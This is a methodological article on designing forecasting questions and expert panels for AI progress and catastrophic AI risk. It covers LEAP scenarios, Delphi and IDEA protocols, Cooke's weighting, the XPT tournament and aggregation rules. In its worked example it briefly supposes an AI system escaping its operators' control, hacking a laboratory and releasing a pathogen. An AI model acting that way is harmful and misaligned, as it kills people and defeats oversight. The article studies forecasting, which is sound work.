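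Every question in this tree has two answers, so in principle its categories have no gaps or overlaps. In practice, two people could disagree about what counts as good or recognisable. Aaronson and Barak warned that the future might mix their worlds or move from one to another. Setting a date for judging the outcome would solve the problem of movement between worlds, but not the problem of mixtures.

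### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

FRI has run a roughly monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a question from the first round with three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans". It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but more slowly than most people.
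- **Moderate progress:** AI is "an effective collaborator across creative, corporate, and technical arenas". It can handle almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI can compete with "the best human minds and workers" and surpass them. It can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and reduce years of research to days, weeks or months.

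A capability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more. It does not matter whether anyone uses it.

These descriptions are not a partition. Each combines many capabilities, and AI in 2030 could match the moderate scenario in software while its robots fall short of the slow one. LEAP's solution is to ask which scenario is "best matching", meaning the closest overall. A panellist can always choose one scenario and can never choose two, so the choices form a partition even though the descriptions don't. The average expert gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. (Strictly, these are predicted shares of a vote that the panel will hold in December 2030.)

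In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that even the slowest scenario is ambitious. Bouchard thought it described something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and would have made the slowest scenario one in which progress more or less stops. In Bouchard's view, the words "best matching" do not solve this, because the three options could still influence how much progress respondents consider normal.

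Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied in a personal capacity that "best matching" does cover anything below the slow scenario and that the panel could understand this. Adding scenarios would make the question more complete but would also burden respondents, who give worse answers when overburdened. Murphy called this a trade-off between parsimony and completeness. The survey's designers favoured parsimony in this question and covered a wider range in others. Some panellists even thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

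Murphy is right that the question will have an answer whatever happens, but the result is easy to misread. Murphy and colleagues misread it themselves when they summarised the 28% as the chance that progress will "plateau at close-to-current levels". That phrase would suit the missing fourth scenario, but not a world with robots that load dishwashers. Nobody can tell how much of the 28% represents the chance of a real plateau. Murphy agreed that the published results should include the "best matching" qualification.

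Progress since 2025 has weakened part of Bouchard's objection. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the software part of the slow scenario no longer looks ambitious. The household robots may still be ambitious. Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect similar robots until mid-2032.

Having only three options may also have raised the panel's 23% for rapid progress, since an even split would give it 33%. The panel's underlying belief would be about 20% if it relied on an even split as much as the Decision Analysis Society did, and about 13% if it relied on one as much as the students did for the Nasdaq. Murphy said that LEAP was running tests for framing effects, which could show whether either correction is needed.

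### Ways to repair a set of categories

The simplest fix is to set thresholds on one variable. An organiser could ask for the longest software task that AI will complete with 80% success at the end of 2030, and offer three categories: under 8 hours, at least 8 but under 40, and 40 or more. Every outcome then fits exactly one category, including a complete stall in progress or a result of exactly 8 hours. The disadvantage is that the question covers only software. The thresholds will also influence the answers, so it is worth giving half the respondents different ones and comparing the results. The organiser could instead drop the thresholds and ask each person for the values that they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of staying below, as LEAP does for many numerical questions.

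An organiser can keep overlapping categories by using a first-match rule, which puts the categories in order and assigns each outcome to the first one that fits. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett in effect used one when they put war ahead of misuse. Readers have to remember that a category's probability then excludes any outcome that also fits an earlier category.

When two variables matter, a grid can divide futures into categories that do not overlap. Chin describes each risk on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm and whether one AI system or several were involved. Those two dimensions give four categories, but all seven would give 192, which is too many to estimate probabilities for.

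When events can overlap, it is better to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each, without requiring the answers to add up to 100%. The organiser can then use the limits on overlapping events to work out what the answers imply together. Separate questions work poorly for exclusive categories, as the Tel Aviv doctors' 164% total shows. If an organiser already has answers like theirs, rescaling can help. Dividing by 1.58, for instance, would turn a 30% forecast from Tetlock's exercise into 19%. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that analysts' average error fell by 61% after researchers made their probabilities consistent and then combined them across analysts. But simple division is correct only if every category was inflated in the same proportion, and the most vivid stories were probably inflated the most.

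A residual category, such as "none of the above", makes any list exhaustive. Since people tend to underestimate its probability, an organiser can ask them to write down what it might contain before they estimate it. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors break up broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail.

### A worked example

Chin examines six catastrophic risks from AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. The list suits Chin's purpose of finding safeguards for each risk. It would not work as a set of answers to the question "Which AI catastrophe will happen first?", because one event could fit several categories and someone who expects no catastrophe would have no answer to choose.

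To repair it, start by defining the event. Let it be the first event before 2051 that kills at least a million people within a year and that, in the judgement of a named panel, would not have happened without AI. Then go down this list and stop at the first category that fits:

1. No such event happens.
2. An AI system caused the deaths while acting outside its operators' control.
3. A government or armed group caused them deliberately in an armed conflict.
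4. Someone else caused them deliberately.
5. Anything else, including accidents.

A few test cases show whether the new categories work.

| Case | Original headings that fit | New category |
|---|---|---|
| An AI escapes control, hacks into a laboratory and releases a pathogen | Weapons, cyber offence, sudden loss of control | 2 |
| A state uses a pathogen designed by AI in a war | Weapons, geopolitical risk | 3 |
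| A design fault in an AI-run power grid causes mass deaths in winter | None clearly | 5 |
| No catastrophe happens | None | 1 |

With this repair, a gradual loss of control that killed nobody would count as category 1, so it needs a separate question. The panel could also disagree about whether an event would have happened without AI.

The order in which people give their probabilities also matters. An even split over the five categories would put the chance of a catastrophe at 80%, because four of the five are catastrophes. A safer method is to ask first how likely a catastrophe of any kind is, and then how that probability divides among categories 2 to 5. A forecaster who says 5% and divides it 40:30:20:10 gives those categories 2%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%, leaving 95% for no catastrophe.

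### The Technological Richter Scale

Categories can also be steps on a single scale. LEAP asked how large AI's net impact on society will be by the end of 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver proposed in the book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale it is named after, it is roughly logarithmic. LEAP used Levels 5 to 10. In the first round, in summer 2025, experts on average gave a 32% chance to Level 9 or above, and the public gave 22%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the average probabilities from April and May 2026:

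| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7: technology of the month, year or decade | A leading brand of windscreen wiper, the VCR, credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel | 24% | 23% |
| 10: event that alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

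Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. But 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. The share of experts who thought Level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose Level 7 in 2025 and Level 8 in 2026.

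An ordered scale has some advantages over LEAP's three scenarios. Someone who can't decide between Levels 8 and 9 will change the average only slightly by choosing the wrong one. The lack of anything below Level 5 does no harm, since AI is already too important to belong there. But people can still disagree about where one level ends and the next begins. FRI considers the question too subjective ever to resolve, and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations rather than for accuracy.

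The number of levels may also influence the answers. An even split over six levels would give the top two a combined 33%, close to the experts' 35%. The experts did not simply split the probability evenly, because they gave Level 8 about twice an even share. But if the weights from Fox and Clemen's membership and Nasdaq questions applied here, merging Levels 9 and 10 into one category would lower their combined probability by about 3 to 7 percentage points.

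The scale also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. AI could reach Level 10 by ending disease and poverty or by killing everyone, so the experts' 11% is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Splitting Level 10 into a good and a bad category would fix this, but it would also tend to raise the total probability people give to Level 10.

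## Running a structured expert panel

Once an organiser has written the questions and settled the categories, experts supply the probabilities. If they do this in an ordinary meeting, the result can depend on who speaks first and who is most senior. Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to limit such effects. The best-known procedures include Delphi, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model, which differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other and whether everyone's answer counts equally.

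The choice of experts can matter as much as the procedure. People who worry about AI may be more willing than others to answer questions about its dangers. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, tries to avoid this problem by writing to every author it can reach from leading publication venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. Their median probability for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as among those who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The 5% was therefore not produced by people with a special interest in the subject, although nobody knows what the other 85% would have answered.

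### Delphi

A Delphi panel works in rounds. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons. The organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may then revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is complete.

In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described an early trial of the Delphi method. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. In the first of five questionnaires, the highest answer was 100 times the lowest. By the last, the highest was about twice the lowest. Nobody has been able to check the answer, so the trial shows that Delphi can produce agreement but not that the agreement was correct.

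Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and harder for them to defer to a famous colleague. But they can still see the majority view, and some may move towards it without having learned anything.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed it and tried it out in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored. It keeps Delphi's private answers but adds a conversation between them:

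1. Each expert investigates the question alone, then gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best estimate, in that order.
2. The group sees everyone's answers without names and discusses the differences with the help of a facilitator, who asks for evidence and counterexamples and does not push for consensus.
3. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
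4. The organiser aggregates the second estimates, usually by taking their mean.

Experts give the extremes first so that they think about how they could be wrong before they commit to a best estimate. If the question is about a quantity or a date, they also say how confident they are that their range contains the true value. The organiser can then stretch or shrink all the ranges to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best estimate for some AI milestone is 2035, with 50% confidence in a range of 2030 to 2045. For an 80% range, the organiser multiplies the distance on each side by 80/50, which gives 2027 to 2051. This adjustment is crude, but without it, two experts who gave the same range with different levels of confidence would appear to agree.

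The discussion is especially useful for questions about AI because many of the terms are vague. Two people who give 2% and 40% for "loss of control" may find that one was imagining a robot uprising and the other a stock market run by software. In that case their numbers don't reflect a disagreement about the future, and the facilitator can fix the definition before they give their second estimates.

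### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert the same weight. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke published a method that weights experts by how well they do on test questions. The organiser knows the answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

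Those values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth will fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time in the long run. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares observed over N test questions s₁ to s₄. The calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ > 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and expected shares. C uses the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (χ²₃) to approximate the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a very poor one.

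An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke added an information score, I. If rᵢ is the fraction of the whole plausible range that interval i covers, each question contributes Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), and I is the average over the questions. Halving the width of every 90% range adds roughly 0.6. The expert's weight is

w = C × I if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise.

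The cut-off α is often 0.05, or the value that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to 100%.

Suppose three experts answer 20 test questions and also estimate the chance that an AI-related loss will exceed some threshold.

| Expert | Test answers in the four intervals | C | I | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
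| Ana | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 81% | 10% |
| Ben | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 19% | 30% |
| Cleo | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0% | 60% |

A plain average of the three estimates is 33%, while Cooke's weights give 14%. Cleo gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fell outside them when only a tenth should have, so Cleo gets no weight. Calibration usually determines the weights because calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores rarely differ more than a few-fold.

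The weights can also depend heavily on a few test answers. If two of Ben's six misses had landed just inside the range, one at each end, Ben would have had a calibration score of 0.62 and a weight of 57%. That would have raised the combined estimate by half, to 21%, even though neither answer had anything to do with the question of interest.

Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the method's apparent success came partly from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke later set the weights using some of the questions and tested them on the rest, and the weights still beat equal weights in most studies. This is good evidence that the method works for quantities like those in the studies, but much weaker evidence that it works for very small probabilities. An expert whose 90% ranges are well calibrated over 20 questions has not shown that they can tell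 a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

### Test questions for an AI panel

A good test question should resemble the question of interest, and the experts should not know its answer. AI benchmarks, standard sets of problems for measuring what models can do, are an obvious source. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that domain experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks. The institute plans to find out what the most accurate forecasters on such questions believe about other topics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks one-year forecasts of five benchmarks and some real-world measures.

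The organiser would need new questions of these kinds, since experts can look up last year's results. A panel in early 2027 could ask experts to forecast benchmark scores that developers will publish by the summer. It could also ask about less familiar quantities, such as the number of AI incidents a public database will record next quarter, or the share of new hires at large technology companies who have at most a year's experience (LEAP already asks about hiring).

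Cooke's calibration score treats questions as independent, but many AI results depend on the same underlying progress, so questions about them are a weaker test of experts than they appear. If one unexpectedly strong model beats ten benchmark forecasts in the same month, an expert gets ten bad marks for one surprise. Another expert who always expects fast progress could get ten good marks from it. Questions about different subjects that resolve at different times would reduce this problem. They would also make it harder for an employee of a leading AI company to do well just by having seen unpublished results.

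### A Delphi study of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study of 24 areas of AI risk with 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. They answered the first round in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November after seeing the panel's comments and the distribution of its ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

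The 24 domains range from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons, unemployment and AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the domains they said they knew, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each domain, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected over the next five years.

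Harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level on any of ten measures. The top levels included more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, infrastructure collapse across several countries, and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. In this scenario, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 domains. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five domains stayed above 10% in this scenario, with averages of 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and unemployment and for concentration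 of power. All 24 domains stayed at 5% or more.

| Domain | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI in conflict with human goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Mitigation reduced these five probabilities by 39% to 58%. It is hard to say what would achieve such a reduction, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigation short, and each expert may have imagined different policies. The panel considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to these risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing them to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

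The two thresholds for catastrophe, a million deaths and a $100 billion loss, are far from equivalent. US government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths about 100 times as bad as the financial loss. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. An expert who gives weapons and cyberattacks a probability of 21% might therefore be thinking mostly of expensive computer crime, while another might be thinking of a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks were already causing that much damage in a year.

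The website version, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adds that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". That is plausible for a million deaths but doubtful for a loss of $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of what the world produces in five years. The two frameworks that Saeri and colleagues cite for this point deal mainly with dams and floods.

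Some features of the procedure probably raised the figures or kept them from changing. People could nominate themselves for the panel, and each rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most. In later rounds, the survey filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made keeping an answer easier than rethinking it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts have no record as forecasters. They describe the results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows almost a tenfold difference.

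The experts' comments on one of the 24 domains, the welfare of AI systems, showed that some were rating harm to AI systems and others harm to people. Saeri and colleagues left the domain out of their charts and warned readers not to treat its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant. With an IDEA-style discussion, a facilitator could have spotted the confusion after the first round.

### Why the 18 risks cannot be added together

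Adding 18 risks of 10% gives 180%, which is impossible. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

If several events each have a 10% probability, and either all of them happen or none do, the probability that at least one happens is also 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel for the probability of an event in at least one domain, and they warn that their results do not imply it is high. Because the events could overlap completely, the panel's averages imply only that this probability is at least 21.5%, the figure for the most likely domain.

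The domains probably overlap a lot. Saeri and colleagues say they designed their list of domains to be a partition, but they acknowledge that some domains overlap in practice. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, the event would plausibly belong to both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competition and poor governance are reasons the other disasters might happen, rather than separate kinds of disaster.

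The risks would also be linked if they all depended on how fast AI improves. Suppose there is a 20% chance of very fast progress, in which case each of the 18 risks has a 40% chance, and each has a 2.5% chance otherwise. Every risk still has a 10% chance overall (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5%). If the risks are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is now 49%, because the catastrophes tend to happen together. The panel's answers fit this model as well as they fit independence. Asking the panel for the chance that any AI catastrophe happens by 2030 would have been more informative than further calculations can be.

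### How wording moves the answers

In 2023 FRI published a test in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Yarrow Bouchard describes the result in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. When people answered with a percentage, their median was 5%. When they saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

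The test changed both the answer format and the examples, so nobody can tell which mattered more. In a discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one commenter thought the odds format was enough to cause the effect, because people mostly hear odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. Another thought the examples caused it. They agreed that an experiment with common events in the odds version and rare ones in the percentage version would help settle the question.

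An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among the XPT's participants because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. That is reasonable, but a much smaller effect could still be very large. If the odds format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 100, a 3% risk would become 0.03%.

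AI Impacts argues that respondents did not mean a tiny probability when they gave the answers behind its 5% median. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to write a whole percentage would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. These are good reasons to doubt that 5% means one in a million, but they do not show that 5% is accurate.

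The odds answer is not obviously better. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 77-year period. Humans are much more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so our natural risk is probably lower. Still, an answer of 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower than the mammal figure, even though it also has to cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. The public may have had no stable opinion for either format to measure.

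Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that assessors use reference examples to choose a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, rather than a precise probability. This avoids false precision and lets people distinguish 0.1% from 0.001% without typing decimals. But the choice of bands and examples will influence the answers, as with any set of categories, so the organiser should test more than one scale.

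Wording has also had a large effect on AI researchers' forecasts. In October 2023, AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 researchers (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

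Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Yet the gap between the two forecasts appeared in more than one survey, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, explains that full automation also requires economic deployment. However, both groups were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered several specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and had tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate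 may have made full automation seem further away.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Some researchers estimated the years for fixed probabilities, while others estimated the probabilities for fixed years. For tasks, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34.

The dates are now of historical interest, since the researchers gave them more than three years ago and the 2023 forecast for tasks was already 13 years earlier than the previous year's. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The 2026 review still used the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts. LEAP is newer, but its questions are different, so its forecasts cannot show whether the gap between tasks and occupations has closed.

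The survey also asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in three ways. The median was 5% for the version that covered any cause involving AI and 10% for the version that covered only a human failure to control AI, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe, as with the analysts in Istanbul who considered a Soviet invasion of Poland.

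### Combining the answers

After the last round, the organiser usually reduces the panel's forecasts to one number. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50%. The organiser could take the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

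| Rule | All five forecasts | Without the 50% forecast | With 0.0001% in place of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.7% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Median | 3% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

The expert who said 50% contributes 10 of the mean's 12.7 percentage points. Changing the most sceptical expert's forecast from one in a thousand to one in a million barely affects the mean, but it lowers the geometric mean of odds by almost three quarters. A single forecast of zero would reduce the geometric mean of odds to zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer forecasts are, which protects it from careless answers but also loses information when those forecasts are well considered.

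The choice can change a policy decision. If a safeguard is worth buying only when the risk is above 5%, an official would buy it based on the mean but not based on either of the other two.

The mean is the right answer if the official believes that one of the five experts has the correct model but has no idea which one. The official's own probability is then the sum of the five forecasts divided by five. Means also still add up to 100% when the categories cover every outcome without overlapping, while medians may not. If three people divide their probability 60:30:10, 10:60:30 and 30:10:60, every median is 30% and the total is 90%.

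The geometric mean of odds is more consistent than the arithmetic mean of probabilities when new evidence arrives. Suppose all five experts learn something that triples their odds of a catastrophe. The geometric mean of their odds also triples, so the combined probability rises to 7.4% whether the organiser combines the forecasts before or after the update. With the arithmetic mean, the order changes the result. Averaging the five revised forecasts gives 22%, but tripling the odds of the original 12.7% average gives 30%.

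For a decision about a catastrophe, the mean seems the safer default, because nobody can yet show which experts to disregard and a 50% forecast from a competent person is a reason for concern. But the organiser should choose the rule for combining forecasts before seeing them, and publish every forecast so that readers can apply another rule. Results from different rules should not be compared. The Delphi study's 10% figures are means, while the XPT's 3% and 0.38% for extinction from AI are medians. If 80 of 100 experts say 3% and 20 say 40%, the mean is 10.4% but the median is 3%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts differed sharply on how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes, so the medians for some of the 18 domains might well be below 10%.

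### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

A combined forecast can be uncertain because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. The law of total variance separates the two. If X is the quantity that the panel is forecasting, and every expert counts equally, then

variance of X = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

If an expert assigns probability p to a yes-or-no event, the variance implied by that forecast is p(1 − p). The five forecasts above have a mean of 0.127, so the total variance is 0.127 × 0.873, or 0.111. The variances implied by the individual forecasts average 0.075, and the variance between the forecasts is 0.036, so disagreement accounts for about a third of the total.

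This calculation helps show what a Delphi panel has achieved by the last round. If all five experts move to 12.7%, the disagreement disappears but the total variance is still 0.111. The experts are, on average, more uncertain than before, and the panel as a whole knows no more than it did. If they all move to 3%, the total variance drops to 0.029, which is an improvement only if the discussion gave them good reasons to be less worried.

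Forecasts of dates require another choice about disagreement. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that the researchers who analyse AI Impacts' survey must first fit a continuous distribution to each person's few answers and then combine the distributions, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose one expert expects a milestone in 2035 with a standard deviation of 5 years, and another expects it in 2055 with a standard deviation of 15. AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year, so the combined variance is the average of the experts' own variances, (25 + 225)/2 = 125, plus the variance between their means, 100. The result is centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 15 years, the square root of 225. An analyst could instead average the two experts' dates at each level of probability. If both distributions are normal, the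 result is still centred on 2045, but its standard deviation is only 10 years, which makes the panel look more certain by hiding much of the disagreement.

Asking for forecasts under several scenarios can also reveal what experts disagree about. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, FRI and three universities surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about AI's economic effects. They asked for forecasts of economic growth both overall and assuming rapid AI progress.

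Suppose two economists agree that annual growth will be 6% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is not. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other gives it 10%, so they expect average growth of 3.6% and 2.4%. The total variance of their pooled forecast is 3.0, of which 0.36, or 12%, comes from their disagreement. Because they disagree only about the speed of AI progress, a year of evidence about AI might bring them closer, but another seminar on growth theory would not.

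## Running a forecasting tournament on questions decades away

On most expert panels, experts face no penalty for careless answers. A forecasting tournament gives people a reason to be accurate, which works well when the questions resolve soon. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a contest among university teams on questions such as whether leaders would lose power in Russia or Zimbabwe. Tetlock and colleagues, whose team won, report that their best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. It beat the plain average of forecasts by untrained people working alone by 60%.

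The XPT tried to extend this approach to 2050 and 2100, which its organisers knew would be difficult. In a design paper published a few months before the tournament began, Karger and colleagues described tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of forecasting existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

### How the XPT worked

In *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, FRI's research director Ezra Karger explains the procedure. The team first spent about six months defining terms, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. It then approached universities, companies and think tanks and advertised online, and about 500 people applied. Analysts chose 80 experts based on their publications and work history: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear war, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run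 risks in general. The other 89 participants were superforecasters.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts worked together, and everyone could revise again.
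4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection of nearer-term questions, such as how much the largest AI experiment would cost. Random selection limits the common trick of skipping questions to get a better average score. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip any question whose probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know the probability exactly, because answering would worsen their average in expectation.

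The organisers offered each participant between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on accuracy and engagement. The bonuses worked differently for different answers:

| What participants wrote | What the bonus depended on |
|---|---|
| Forecasts for dates up to 2030 | The outcome, under a proper scoring rule, with payments in 2024 and 2030 |
| Their own probabilities for later dates | Nothing |
| Predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say about later dates | How close they came to those groups' forecasts |
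| Explanations of their forecasts | How persuasive they were, combined with the writer's accuracy in predicting other people's forecasts |

FRI put the money for the outcome bonuses in escrow, so nobody had to rely on FRI still having funds in 2030. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, calls the long-run forecasts "incentivized", and people did have to think about the questions to predict each other's answers. But nobody stood to gain or lose money by the headline figures, which come from the second row of the table and include the medians of 3% and 0.38% for extinction from AI.

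The persuasion bonuses give forecasters a reason to share what they know, which in an ordinary contest would only help their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading Metaculus forecaster who had started to comment less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. In a $50,000 contest on AI progress, the organisers had to require at least three comments from each participant after a quiet first round. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a whole group for the accuracy of its combined forecast, which makes sharing worthwhile. The XPT could not do that for forecasts about 2100, and its persuasion bonuses were a weaker substitute because nobody can yet check whether a persuasive explanation moved people in the right direction. In their published paper, Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months.

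### Dropouts, effort and selection

About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. That would leave roughly 72 superforecasters and 39 experts, a ratio of nearly two to one between groups that began almost equal in size. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the dropout was a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but not for the overall estimates, because those who stayed barely changed their forecasts. The second point is convincing because the median for extinction from AI uses forecasts from 29 of the 32 AI experts, so it probably includes some who later left.

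Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results described how the work wore them down. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics. Feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time this participant had forgotten the details. The team consisted of "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant wanted calls and doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

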